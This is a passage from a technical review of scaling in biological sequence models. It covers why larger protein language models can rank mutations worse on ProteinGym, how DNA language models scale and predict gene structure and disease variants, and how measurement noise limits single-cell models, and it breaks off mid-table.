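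The exponents for both kinds of learned code are above the 0.027 that Cheng and colleagues found for next-letter models, but the fits are uncertain. Pourmirzaei and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They took the lowest losses from points throughout each run, many of them partway through a learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed this practice for Kaplan's exponent. The amino-acid models also made four passes over UniRef50, and Cheng and colleagues had already found diminishing returns from repeated passes over that database. The compute figures leave out the training of ESM-2 and of the network that assigns the codes.

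The missing floor could explain much of the difference. The codes come from the letters and convert back almost perfectly, so both versions of a protein hold nearly the same information. The floor, which is the loss per position of a perfect model, is therefore nearly the same for both. If models start further above the floor on codes than on letters, the curve for codes will look steeper even if both gaps shrink at the same rate.

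The learned codes did reduce a common failure of next-letter models, writing long repetitive strings. Across 12,000 samples from each of the largest models, 43.0% of the amino-acid model's proteins were repetitive, compared with 19.9% for the model trained on codes. After the team filtered these out, the amino-acid model's proteins had higher confidence scores from the structure-prediction program, 65.3 to 59.9. *Adaptive Protein Tokenization* (2026) found that loss on learned structure tokens fell as models grew from 30 million to 250 million parameters, but cautions that such gains need not carry over to downstream tasks.

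## Proteins: why larger models can predict mutations less well

Protein language models are commonly used for fitness prediction, which means ranking mutated versions of a protein by how well they work. A clinic may want to know whether a patient's mutation is harmful, and an enzyme maker may want the ten most promising variants out of thousands. Loss on natural sequences keeps falling as models grow, but in most model families the rankings stop improving by about 3 billion parameters, often earlier, and then get worse.

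### How a model scores a mutation

A masked model scores a mutation by hiding the letter at that position and comparing two probabilities:

score = ln p(mutant letter) − ln p(natural letter)

Suppose a protein naturally has leucine at some position. When that amino acid is hidden, the model assigns probabilities of 30% to leucine, 10% to valine and 0.2% to proline. The log-likelihood ratio is then ln(0.10/0.30) = −1.1 for changing leucine to valine and −5.0 for changing it to proline, so the model predicts that the change to proline is far more harmful. This score is zero-shot because the model was never trained on laboratory measurements of the protein. Scoring all 5,700 single-amino-acid changes in a protein of 300 amino acids takes 300 runs of the model, one per hidden position.

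In a next-letter model, changing one letter of a protein sequence alters the predictions for every later letter, so researchers compare the likelihood of the whole mutant sequence with that of the natural one. If a protein has several mutations, the usual method for masked models adds up their separate scores and therefore misses cases where one mutation makes up for another.

### How ProteinGym checks the ranking

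The standard test is the *ProteinGym* benchmark (Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, 2023). It includes 217 laboratory experiments on substitutions, covering 2.4 million mutants. Most are deep mutational scans, in which a laboratory makes thousands of variants of one protein and measures each, for example by how fast cells that carry it grow.

For each experiment, the benchmark compares the model's ranking with the laboratory's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. It uses only the order because a model's score has no laboratory units. The experiments measure five types of property: activity, binding, expression (how much of the protein cells make), stability, and organismal fitness (how well the organism carrying the protein grows). The headline score averages within each type and then across the five, so the many stability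 experiments don't dominate.

### The peak

*ProGen2* (2022) reported that average fitness prediction in a family of next-letter models peaked at 764 million parameters and declined in larger models, although these fitted natural sequences better. *RITA* (2022) found steady improvement with size on 87 experiments, but its largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, report the same decline in three more families.

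| Model family | Largest model | Effect of size on mutation rankings |
|---|---|---|
| RITA | 1.2 billion | Rankings improve up to the largest model |
| ProGen2 | 6.4 billion | Best at 764 million, then worse |
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | 650 million beats 3 billion and 15 billion |
| ProGen3 | 46 billion | 1 billion and 3 billion beat 10 billion and 46 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 3 billion beats 10 billion and 100 billion |

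Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, brought these results together in a May 2025 essay, *Have we hit the scaling wall for protein language models?* According to a review of the field, *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026), the essay reported that mutation prediction plateaus at about 1 billion parameters and gets worse at about 5 billion, across several model families. The review found that newer models on the leaderboard had not changed this pattern.

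ESM-2's score for predicting mutations falls slightly, from 0.419 with 650 million parameters to 0.401 with 15 billion. But developers expect a model 23 times larger to do better, and ESM-2's larger models do have lower loss. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) scored mutations using the output of each layer in turn. In ESM-2 models with 650 million parameters or more, the middle layers already ranked mutations well and the later ones added little.

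### Why higher likelihood can mean worse rankings

Hou and colleagues propose that larger models reach a lower loss by giving more probability to the natural letters. The 20 probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising the natural letter's probability lowers the others, and every mutation scores worse.

A model cannot rank mutations if it gives them all the same score. This happens when a model has learned nothing and gives all 20 letters the same probability, so every mutation scores zero. It also happens when a model gives every natural letter a probability of 1, so every mutation scores minus infinity.

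The rank correlation falls because the scores differ less between positions. Lowering all the scores wouldn't by itself hurt a rank correlation, which depends only on their order. Suppose a protein tolerates changes at position A but not at position B. A moderately confident model might give the natural letter a probability of 20% at A and 80% at B. If the other 19 letters share the remainder equally, mutations score about −1.6 at A and −4.3 at B. A larger model might give 99% at A and 99.5% at B, for scores of about −7.5 and −8.2. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 2.8 to 0.7, so ordinary errors in the probabilities can easily reverse the order.

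PTEN, a protein that protects against cancer, is an example. About 20% of its mutations are harmful in the laboratory, and the measurements form two separate groups. The smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, scores nearly every mutation close to zero. The 15-billion-parameter model gives nearly every amino acid in the natural protein a probability close to 1, so it scores most mutations as very harmful. Both models' scores have correlations below 0.3 with the results of the two PTEN experiments, one measuring cell growth and the other stability. The 150-million-parameter model reproduces the two groups, and its correlations are 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

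Hou and colleagues then looked at 154 ProteinGym experiments, with nearly 487,000 single mutations. Prediction was best when a protein's average loss per letter was about 1.2 nats, or a typical probability of about 30% for the natural letter, and was worse at higher and lower losses. Within the best range, ESM-2 models of every size did about equally well, which is strong evidence that size affects prediction mainly by changing the likelihood the model gives a protein. The 650-million-parameter model predicts best on average because it puts more proteins in that range, though PTEN reaches it with a smaller model.

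The same hump appeared in masked models with other designs and in models that use protein structure. It was weaker in next-letter models, which also had lower best scores. Hou and colleagues suggest that these models do worse because they can't use the letters on both sides of a mutation at once.

They also measured separately two skills that the overall correlation combines. As the likelihood rose, models got better and then worse at identifying which positions are sensitive to change, but they kept getting better at identifying which of the 19 replacements is worst at a given position. Every model on the benchmark is weak at the second skill, with an average correlation below 0.3. Most of a model's score therefore comes from finding the sensitive positions, the skill that overconfidence damages.

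### What the likelihood should match

A moderate likelihood is useful because it tends to agree with how related proteins have varied during evolution. A multiple sequence alignment lines up the related sequences so that matching positions share a column. If nearly every relative has the same letter in a column, changing it is probably harmful. Models built from one family's alignment turn this variation directly into probabilities. The two alignment-only methods in the comparison, a simple frequency table and a neural network called EVE, show no hump.

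Hou and colleagues compared ESM-2 with these family models. ESM-2 ranked mutations better when its probabilities followed the family model's more closely from position to position, and the match was closest at moderate likelihood. The largest ESM-2 model separated sensitive positions from tolerant ones less well than EVE did. At the 10% of positions where EVE was most confident, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible replacements were harmful, compared with 1.6 at the 10% where it was least confident. For the largest ESM-2 model, the figures were 9.0 and 3.9.

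A general model's likelihood depends on more than fitness. Proteins with many relatives in the training data, or one very close relative, tend to get higher likelihoods. Likelihoods also vary by chance. Five copies of ESM-1v, an earlier Meta model, differed only in their random seeds, yet about 10% of ProteinGym's proteins had losses that differed by more than 0.5 nats between copies. One mouse protein had a loss of 1.1 in one copy and 2.3 in another.

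Weinstein and colleagues earlier proposed that larger models do worse because they estimate the distribution of natural sequences too accurately, since that distribution reflects shared ancestry as well as fitness. Hou and colleagues reply that a masked model's likelihood for a whole protein hardly correlates with the likelihood from family models, so better estimation cannot fully explain the decline. Their reply doesn't rule out a contribution from ancestry, so both accounts could be partly right.

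### Raising the likelihood on purpose

Hou's evidence compares proteins that differ in many ways besides their likelihood. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, came closer to an experiment. They first found the same hump in ESM-2 and ProGen2 across all 217 ProteinGym experiments. They called proteins with very high likelihood over-preferred and those with very low likelihood under-preferred. The largest models performed much worse on proteins to whose letters they gave probabilities near 1.

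They then estimated which training sequences had raised the likelihood of four well-known proteins. A few sequences had most of the influence, and an ordinary search for relatives found many of them. So, to change the likelihood directly, they trained the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 further for each experiment on the protein's 1,000 closest relatives, without laboratory measurements.

| Which proteins received extra training | Average rank correlation |
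|---|---|
| None | 0.419 |
| All | 0.377 |
| Only those with low likelihood (average log probability below −1.4) | 0.443 |

As the hump predicts, the extra training helped proteins that began with a low likelihood and harmed those that began with a high one, and the effect grew with more training. Gordon and colleagues suspect that extra training on an already familiar protein makes the model memorise chance patterns inherited from the protein's ancestors.

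The gain of 0.024 is probably slightly overstated, because they picked the threshold from 11 candidates by its score on the same benchmark. The threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 25%, close to Hou's optimum of 30%. The two groups used largely the same models and experiments, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

### More sequences, year by year

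Enlarging the dataset instead of the model also gives uneven results. AMPLIFY is a family of masked models, with one model trained on each yearly release of UniRef100, the fullest version of the UniRef database, from 2011 to 2024. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested all 14 on 213 ProteinGym experiments. Models trained on later releases generally scored better, but scores fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. The best model reached an average correlation of only 0.38.

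The unevenness is weak evidence for Spinner and colleagues' interpretation that the data have not reached saturation. A noisy curve can't show whether the next billion sequences would help, and with one training run per year, some of the movement may be chance, like the variation Hou found between random seeds. Spinner and colleagues also show that UniRef100 has grown much faster than the versions that merge similar sequences, so a growing share of the new entries are close relatives of old ones.

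Predictions tended to improve with data from later years for proteins with many known relatives, but showed weak or declining trends for those with few. Predictions of organismal fitness improved most consistently, which makes sense because natural selection acts on whole organisms. For beta-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, the correlation rose from about 0.25 with the earliest data to more than 0.6.

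Laboratory data gave the same result for beta-lactamase much faster. A simple regression trained on a single 2012 experiment predicted later experiments with a correlation of about 0.6, whichever AMPLIFY model supplied its inputs. The zero-shot score reached that level only with the 2020 data. The comparison favours the regression, because the later experiments measured nearly the same mutations, but it shows that waiting for more sequences is inefficient when someone can measure the protein itself.

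### What beats size

The original ProteinGym results show how little a large model adds to a good alignment. Notin and colleagues reported these average correlations:

| Method | Information used | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Letter frequencies at each position | Alignment | 0.359 |
| ProGen2, 6.4 billion parameters | Sequence only | 0.391 |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | Sequence only | 0.401 |
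| ESM-IF1 | Protein structure | 0.422 |
| EVE | Alignment | 0.439 |
| GEMME | Alignment | 0.455 |
| TranceptEVE | Alignment and language model | 0.456 |

The method in the first row does little more than count, and the 15-billion-parameter model beats it by only 0.042. GEMME, a statistical method with no large neural network, beats the same model by 0.054. The best methods add information about the particular protein, which a model trained on many different proteins may have lost or distorted.

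EVE, which relies on alignments, needs a separate model for each protein family, and training them for the benchmark took Hou and colleagues about a week on ten GPUs. Alignments also don't help with proteins that have no known relatives. Newer designs therefore combine sources of information. According to arogozhnikov, ProSST, which reads a protein's structure alongside its sequence, led the ProteinGym leaderboard in early 2026. Its mutation rankings were best at about 110 million parameters and declined beyond that size even though its perplexity kept improving, so adding structure raised the peak but didn't prevent the decline in larger models.

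Another approach is retrieval, which gives a model related proteins as context for each prediction. PoET began this line of work, and Profluent reports that its E1 models improve with size up to 600 million parameters, the largest version built. That is too small to show whether retrieval avoids the decline. DNA models, which are trained on much more genetic sequence, rank near the bottom of the same leaderboard.

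For users who have only a general model, Hou and colleagues recommend comparing its position-by-position likelihoods with those of a simple family model built from an alignment, and trusting its mutation scores when the correlation is about 0.5 or higher. For training new models, they suggest adding agreement with the alignment to the objective, but they have not tested this.

### Where larger models still help

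The hump implies that larger models should do better on proteins whose likelihood is still too low. Viral proteins are under-represented in sequence databases, and Gurev and colleagues found that larger models rank their mutations better. Hou and colleagues show that viral proteins and proteins designed from scratch are still on the rising side of the curve. *ProGen2* had found hints of this in 2022, when its larger models did better on sequences far from any natural protein. So a virologist could reasonably choose a larger version of the same model than a cancer geneticist would.

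Training on laboratory measurements may also prevent the decline in larger models. A supervised model predicts fitness directly, so it doesn't need to divide a fixed total probability among 20 amino acids, and Hou and colleagues do not expect its performance to decline with size. The main evidence comes from *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, where larger ProGen3 models gained more from such training. In arogozhnikov's reading, the trained models usually kept improving past 3 billion parameters, where the untuned models peaked.

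Other results show less benefit from larger models. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) used ESM-2 to guide a computer search for improved proteins. Without fine-tuning, larger models mostly did better. But a 35-million-parameter model fine-tuned on proteins related to the target beat the untuned 15-billion-parameter model on most tasks, and the size of the fine-tuned model made little difference. VespaG, a small network trained on top of ESM-2 to reproduce GEMME's scores, works best with the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2.

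In these studies, labels improve predictions more than any change in model size. In *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026), the best zero-shot method, ProSST, had an average correlation of 0.597. A supervised method reached 0.686 with labels for 5% of the variants and 0.825 with labels for half of them.

Such figures depend heavily on how researchers choose the test variants. If they split variants at random, the training set usually includes other mutations at the same positions, and a model can do well by learning which positions are sensitive. In Notin's results, a regression using only the amino acid at each position scored 0.579 on random splits but 0.064 on stretches of the protein absent from its training data. The best supervised model, ProteinNPT, fell from 0.730 to 0.547, so some of what it learned carries over to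 new positions.

Earlier work had already cast doubt on the value of scale for supervised use. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 transfer-learning experiments, training small predictors for new tasks on the internal representations of pretrained models. Almost all tasks benefited from pretraining, but most did not keep improving with more pretraining because they relied on simple features that the models had learned early.

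Finally, the average score may hide what matters to a particular user. In *The problem with ProteinGym*, Carlin objects that the benchmark's experiments are nearly unrelated tasks, some of which depend on information the model isn't given, such as which drug or partner molecule a binding experiment used when the model sees only the protein sequence. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scores 0.523 on stability but only 0.327 on binding. When Carlin correlated model size with score separately for each experiment, the relationship varied widely, and in some experiments larger models were clearly better.

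Carlin suggests judging new models on a subset of experiments, perhaps those where scores rise with model size. But a benchmark made only of such experiments will always show that size helps. Carlin's other suggestion, drawn from work at the biotechnology company Ginkgo, avoids this problem by testing models on the kind of protein and measurement the user cares about and choosing the one that does best.

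## DNA: predicting the next letter and predicting function

Biologists write DNA as a sequence of four letters, A, C, G and T, each standing for a chemical unit. Genes encode proteins in three-letter groups called codons, most of which specify an amino acid. The rest of a genome includes switches that control when genes are active and, in humans, long stretches with no known function. A DNA language model trains on all of this, so one model could in principle score a mutation in a protein, a switch or an RNA molecule. But much of its training data may have little to do with function.

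### Four letters and a high floor

A model that gives each of the four DNA letters equal probability has a loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats per letter, and a perplexity of 4. Useful models fall in the narrow range between that loss and the lowest achievable loss. Most DNA papers report perplexity, and a perplexity of 3.1 corresponds to a loss of 1.13 nats per letter.

These figures apply to models that read one letter at a time. The widely used Nucleotide Transformer models read blocks of six letters. There are 4,096 possible blocks, so random guessing gives a loss of 8.3 nats per block, or 1.386 per letter. Other models read common strings of varying length. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 DNA models on 100 tasks and found that no tokenisation was best throughout. In its 11 matched pairs of models, the better scheme depended on the network and the training data.

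The floor depends on natural selection. As in proteins, letters stay predictable where changes harm the organism. Elsewhere, mutations accumulate and the sequence drifts towards randomness. Much of the human genome is under little selection, whereas genes fill most of a bacterial genome. Other animals share little of the human sequence. *RAGenome* (Marin, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of the entries in an alignment of 100 vertebrate genomes to the human one are gaps, meaning that the other species has no matching letter. In the most conserved 5% of the human genome, 41% are gaps.

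To illustrate the effect on a scaling curve, suppose ten times the compute lowers the loss on letters under selection from 1.20 to 1.00 nats but leaves the loss on all other letters at 1.38 nats.

| | Gene-dense genome | Sparse genome |
|---|---|---|
| Letters under selection | 90% | 10% |
| Average loss before | 1.218 | 1.362 |
| Average loss after | 1.038 | 1.342 |
| Reduction in loss | 15% | 1.5% |
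| Compute exponent, fitted without a floor | 0.07 | 0.006 |

Both models have learned the same amount about the letters that matter, but scaling appears to have failed on the sparse genome. Real genomes are more complicated. The human genome contains many near-copies of the same repeated sequences, which a model can learn to predict even though most of them do nothing for the organism. A falling loss on human DNA may therefore reflect better recall of repeats as much as better knowledge of genes.

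### Scaling experiments, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 Mamba paper introduced a network that carries a running summary along the sequence instead of comparing every letter with all earlier ones. It reports models of 200,000 to 40 million parameters trained on a single human genome. Each model trained on 10 billion letters, or two to three passes through the genome. Perplexity fell smoothly with model size, but the paper fits no scaling exponent. Because every model trained on the same number of letters, the larger ones used more compute, so the curves can't show how to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

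In *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo* (2024), Nguyen, Poli and colleagues fit a scaling law using the isoFLOP approach. Their data were 300 billion letters, mostly from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and the viruses that infect them. Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford group involved in the work, describes a sweep of 300 models with 6 million to 1 billion parameters. The sweep covered four designs: a transformer, Mamba, Hyena (which combines distant letters through long learned filters) and StripedHyena (which adds a few attention layers to Hyena).

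The transformer had clearly worse perplexity at every budget from 8 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Hyena and StripedHyena improved fastest as compute grew. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) reports that the designs rank differently on DNA than on text split into word pieces. Hestness and colleagues had found that a better design lowers the curve without changing its slope. On DNA the slope also seems to depend on the design, so there may be no single scaling exponent.

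Evo has 7 billion parameters, seven times as many as the largest model in the sweep. Under the fitted law, its best training length was about 250 billion letters, or 36 per parameter, and Nguyen and colleagues used 300 billion in the first phase of training. They chose StripedHyena partly because it lost less performance than the transformer or Mamba when trained for longer than the optimum.

In *HybriDNA*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on DNA from 845 species. Loss fell with each increase in size. They describe this as adhering to scaling laws, but they didn't fit one, so they showed only that larger models do better. Each model was trained on 250 billion letters in the main phase, so the largest used about 23 times the compute of the smallest.

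Evo 2, the successor to Evo, extends the training data to all domains of life, including animals and plants. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion letters. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, describe its design, StripedHyena 2, which mixes short, medium and long filters with some attention. They compared designs with 7 billion parameters after training on 400 billion letters. Perplexity was 3.09 with attention alone and 2.83 with the best mixture, a difference of 0.09 nats per letter. Because they compared the designs at only one size, these results can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent.

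The exponent for StripedHyena 2 comes from a different group, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026). In *dnaHNet*, they trained over 100 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on 144 billion letters from bacteria and archaea. Their own model, dnaHNet, learns to group letters into chunks before the main network processes them, which saves compute. Without codon labels, it learned chunk boundaries that follow the three-letter pattern of genes. The group fitted perplexity as a power of compute, and the last two columns below are calculated from their exponents.

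| Design | Exponent for perplexity | Cut in perplexity from 10× compute | Fall in loss, nats per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| dnaHNet | 0.06 | 13% | 0.14 |
| StripedHyena 2 | 0.04 | 9% | 0.09 |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 2% | 0.02 |

Exponents for perplexity have to be converted before they can be compared with exponents for loss. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a power law for perplexity makes the loss fall by the same number of nats for every tenfold increase in compute. Extended far enough, this formula would predict a negative loss, which is impossible, so it can only describe a limited range. The compute budgets here covered a 20-fold range. Dividing the perplexity exponent by the current loss gives a local loss exponent. At a loss of about 1.1 nats, that is roughly 0.05 for dnaHNet and 0.04 for StripedHyena 2, close to Kaplan's 0.05 for text and above Cheng's 0.027 for next-letter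 protein models. Bacterial DNA therefore doesn't look unusually hard to scale on.

dnaHNet's lead over StripedHyena 2, the second-best design, is clearer than the difference between their scaling exponents. The lead grew from 0.078 perplexity points at 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.118 at 6 × 10¹⁹. At perplexities near 3, that growth implies exponents less than 0.01 apart, but the published exponents are 0.02 apart.

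At 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best StripedHyena 2 model had 166 million parameters and trained on 68 billion letters, or about 410 letters per parameter. Evo's figure of 36 was for a budget roughly 130 times larger. If the two results are comparable, the best model size grows much faster than the best amount of data, as it did for masked protein models. But the results come from different teams and two generations of the design, and two points give a poor estimate of an exponent.

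*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) is a useful check on the ranking of designs because it repeated each training run three times. At 1 billion parameters, on DNA sequenced from environmental samples, every mixture of Hyena and attention beat a full transformer, and the best mixture reached a perplexity of 2.77. The paper compares designs at only one size, so its results can't be used to estimate scaling exponents either.

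### Reading more of the genome at once

A model's context length is the number of letters it can use at once. It matters more for DNA than for proteins because a typical protein has a few hundred letters, while a human gene can have many thousands, and the DNA that switches it on or off may be even farther away. Doubling the context length quadruples the computation needed for standard attention, which is the main reason for designs such as Hyena and Mamba.

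Ku and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on windows longer than its original 8,192 letters. Validation perplexity fell from 2.78 at about 32,000 letters to 2.60 at about 1 million, which lowers the loss by 0.07 nats per letter. A model of the same size had reached 2.83 after 400 billion letters with the 8,192-letter window, so five times more data and a fourfold longer window had together lowered the loss by only 0.02 nats per letter. The gain per doubling of length was larger for the longest windows than for the shortest. Because each longer window came with extra training, the figures don't isolate the effect of length.

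Marin and colleagues isolated the effect of input length by testing the same saved models on inputs of different lengths, and gene finding improved with every increase. Gene finding here means labeling each letter of human DNA as part of a coding segment, an intron (a stretch that the cell cuts out of the message before making the protein), a boundary between the two, or neither. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for chance. During training, the MCC rose from 0.47 to 0.52 when the window grew from 1,024 letters to 4,096. Longer windows help because the two ends of an intron can be thousands of letters apart, and a short window can't contain both.

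Longer windows did not improve Marin and colleagues' scores on disease variants, which stayed flat throughout training. Ma and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model also did no better with longer windows when tested zero-shot on variants that change how active a gene is. Its AUROC was 0.51 at every length, about the same as guessing. After training on labelled examples, its AUROC rose from 0.71 with 8,000 letters of context to 0.74 with 131,000.

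Long inputs don't help without enough training, either. HyenaDNA, an early model with 7 million parameters, accepts a million letters but scored only 0.33 on gene finding.

### Disease variants: alignments against scale

Clinicians want to know whether a one-letter change in a patient's DNA is harmful. Researchers test models on ClinVar, a public archive of human variants that laboratories have classified. As for proteins, they score each variant by comparing the model's probabilities for the original and changed letters. Marin and colleagues compared large models that read a single sequence with smaller ones that also receive the matching DNA of other species. The GPU hours are approximate, and Marin and colleagues estimated the figure for Evo 2 themselves.

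| Model | Parameters | Uses an alignment | GPU hours | Gene finding (MCC) | Disease variants (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN-MSA | 86 million | Yes | 20 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| GPN-Star | 200 million | Yes | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| RAGenome | 168 million | Yes | 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 2.5 billion | No | 215,000 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | No | over 1 million | 0.81 | 0.80 |

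GPN-MSA used about 20 GPU hours and beat a model that used over a million. As with proteins, an alignment shows directly which letters evolution has kept, in this case across 100 vertebrates. A single-sequence model must infer this from patterns spread over thousands of genomes. Evo 2 evidently learned to do so to some extent, since its score of 0.80 is far from chance, while Nucleotide Transformer barely did. Scale can substitute for an alignment here, but the extra compute makes little sense for a user who only cares about variants.

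ClinVar may flatter the alignment models somewhat, because laboratories can count conservation across species as evidence when they classify a variant.

The order reverses for gene finding, where Evo 2 is far ahead. GPN-MSA and GPN-Star read only 128 letters at a time because they process every species at every position, including gaps in the alignment. Marin and colleagues' RAGenome drops the gaps and samples species from different branches of the evolutionary tree, so it can read 13,312 letters. This brings its performance closer to that of the large models, with a small fraction of their compute. RAGenome can't be used on a sequence that has no alignment, and Marin and colleagues trained only one size, so nobody knows yet how this kind of model scales.

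### Protein fitness and the choice of genomes

Without labelled examples, Evo predicted the effects of mutations on bacterial proteins about as well as leading protein language models, but it could not predict them at all for human proteins. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this failure to training data that contained no human or animal DNA. They also found that Evo predicted mutation effects better when it assigned a higher likelihood to a protein's natural sequence, a dependence that also limits protein language models.

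In Shah and colleagues' tests, models trained with more compute were better at predicting the fitness of proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* and at identifying which genes a bacterium needs to survive. To identify those genes, they inserted a stop signal near the start of each gene and measured how far the model's likelihood for the sequence dropped. The models had at most 1 billion parameters and were trained with at most 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is too little to rule out the kind of decline seen in large protein models.

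Ledneva and colleagues tested the choice of genomes more systematically by comparing models matched on design, tokenisation and size. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations and measured its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

- Training on many species instead of humans alone added only 0.018 on average over six pairs, although the gain reached 0.076 for predicting which DNA is open for the cell to read.
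- Training on a broad mix of species instead of mainly microbes added 0.084 over two pairs, and 0.222 for finding splice sites, the boundaries of introns. Bacteria have almost no introns, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn these.
- Training on selected genes of complex organisms instead of whole genomes from many species added 0.063, but in a single pair.

Larger models tended to score higher on the same benchmark, but by less than loss curves would suggest. The rank correlation between parameter count and average score was 0.57. Models above 1 billion parameters beat those below 200 million by 0.075 on average, which is less than the effect of choosing the wrong genomes. In 25 cases, a model beat another at least five times its size. Designs also ranked differently than they did on loss. A transformer beat a Mamba-type model of similar size by 0.131, even though transformers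 had the worst loss curves on single letters. Both models read strings of letters rather than single letters, which may suit a transformer better.

The effect of size varied by task within Ma and colleagues' family of three models. The MCC for detecting human promoters (the sites where the cell starts copying a gene) rose from 0.837 at 300 million parameters to 0.881 at 7 billion. For chemical marks on yeast DNA packaging, it rose slightly to 0.690 at 3 billion and then fell to 0.653 at 7 billion.

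### Sequences that evolution never produced

Engineers often want DNA that no organism has. Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, tested whether models can detect when such DNA is broken. They started with artificial gene constructs that combine parts from distantly related species and use promoters known to work in bacteria, yeast or human cells. Some promoters are random sequences. They then moved one part to a position that stops the gene from working, for example by putting the signal that ends transcription before the gene. A model passed if it gave the broken versions a significantly lower likelihood than the originals.

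Nine of the 12 models passed the tests for fewer than half of the mutation types on at least one of five datasets. Only Evo 2 (7 billion parameters) and GENERanno (0.5 billion) did well consistently. GENERanno trained on about a twelfth as much data as Evo 2, chosen from active regions of genomes. Within four model families, larger versions did not do consistently better.

Success depended heavily on the likelihood the model assigned to the original construct. In one bacterial dataset, Nucleotide Transformer failed almost completely on the least likely constructs but succeeded on well over 80% of mutations in the most likely ones. Models also did worse when a mutation disrupted more steps of gene expression, which should have made the damage easier to detect. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and do not understand mechanism.

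That conclusion is reasonable for most of the models, but the test is hard because moving a part leaves nearly every letter next to its old neighbours. Only the junctions look odd unless a model has learned the order of parts over a long distance. Jiang and colleagues also inferred from rules of biology that the rearranged constructs don't work, without testing them in cells.

### Learning from laboratory measurements

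Another approach is to train a model directly on measurements of function. Enformer takes a stretch of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements along it, such as where proteins bind and how active nearby genes are. In Ledneva and colleagues' benchmark, its overall rank was only moderate, but it led all 40 models on protein binding sites, enhancers (switches that raise a gene's activity) and a broader group of regulatory tasks. Its training data, measurements from human and mouse cells, closely match those tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model's design.

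AlphaGenome, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, belongs to the same family and also trains directly on experimental data. The loss for such models measures errors in predicted experimental results rather than predicted letters, so the scaling laws for DNA language models don't describe how they improve. Sequencing more genomes would not extend their training data, which requires more experiments that cost far more per letter than sequencing does. The newest version of Nucleotide Transformer uses a third approach, training first on raw sequence and then on laboratory measurements, so the two kinds of data can be scaled separately.

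## Single cells: measurement noise as a limit on scaling

Models of genomes and proteins can mostly ignore measurement error because sequencing machines misread fewer than one DNA letter in a hundred, but models of gene activity cannot. Cells copy active genes into RNA molecules called transcripts, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts the transcripts of each gene in each cell. This gives a list of about 20,000 counts per cell, most of them zero. Biologists use these lists to tell cell types apart and to see how cells respond to a disease, a drug or the loss of a gene.

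Single-cell RNA sequencing misses most of the transcripts in a cell. If it catches 20% of them, a gene with three transcripts reads as zero about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Small counts are also unreliable, because random sampling typically shifts a count by about the square root of its expected value. A count expected to be 100 is typically off by about 10, or 10%, while a count expected to be 4 is off by about 2, or 50%.

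### Noise as a scaling axis

Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025), in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, measured the cost of this noise by adding more of it. They took four datasets of roughly 70,000 to 10 million cells, discarded a growing share of the transcripts, and retrained their models at each level. The models turn each cell into a short list of numbers, its representation. The team then estimated how much the representation reveals about something the model never saw, such as the age of the embryo the cell came from. They expressed this in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The results fit the formula

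I(u) = I_max − ½ log₂[(u/ū + 1) / (u/ū + 2^(−2 I_max))]

I(u) is the information the model captures with u transcripts per cell, and I_max is the information it would capture from noise-free measurements of the same number of cells. The constant ū describes how robust the model is to noise. At ū transcripts per cell, noise-free measurement would add at most half a bit. Each doubling of transcripts adds up to half a bit when u is well below ū, and the curve flattens towards I_max when u is above ū.

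The formula comes from the theory of signals sent through a noisy channel. A Poisson count with an average of λ also has a variance of λ, so its signal-to-noise ratio is λ²/λ = λ, which grows in proportion to the number of transcripts. Gowri and colleagues fitted the same formula to image and protein models, with an average R² of 0.979 across 193 curves. Protein representations stayed stable until about one amino acid in 1,000 was wrong, a much higher error rate than that of modern sequencing.

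Inverting the formula gives the number of transcripts per cell that a model needs to reach 90% of its own maximum. The table compares Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's genes in order of activity, with scVI, a network that compresses the counts into 16 numbers.

| What the representation should reveal | Transcripts measured per cell | Needed by Geneformer | Needed by scVI |
|---|---|---|---|
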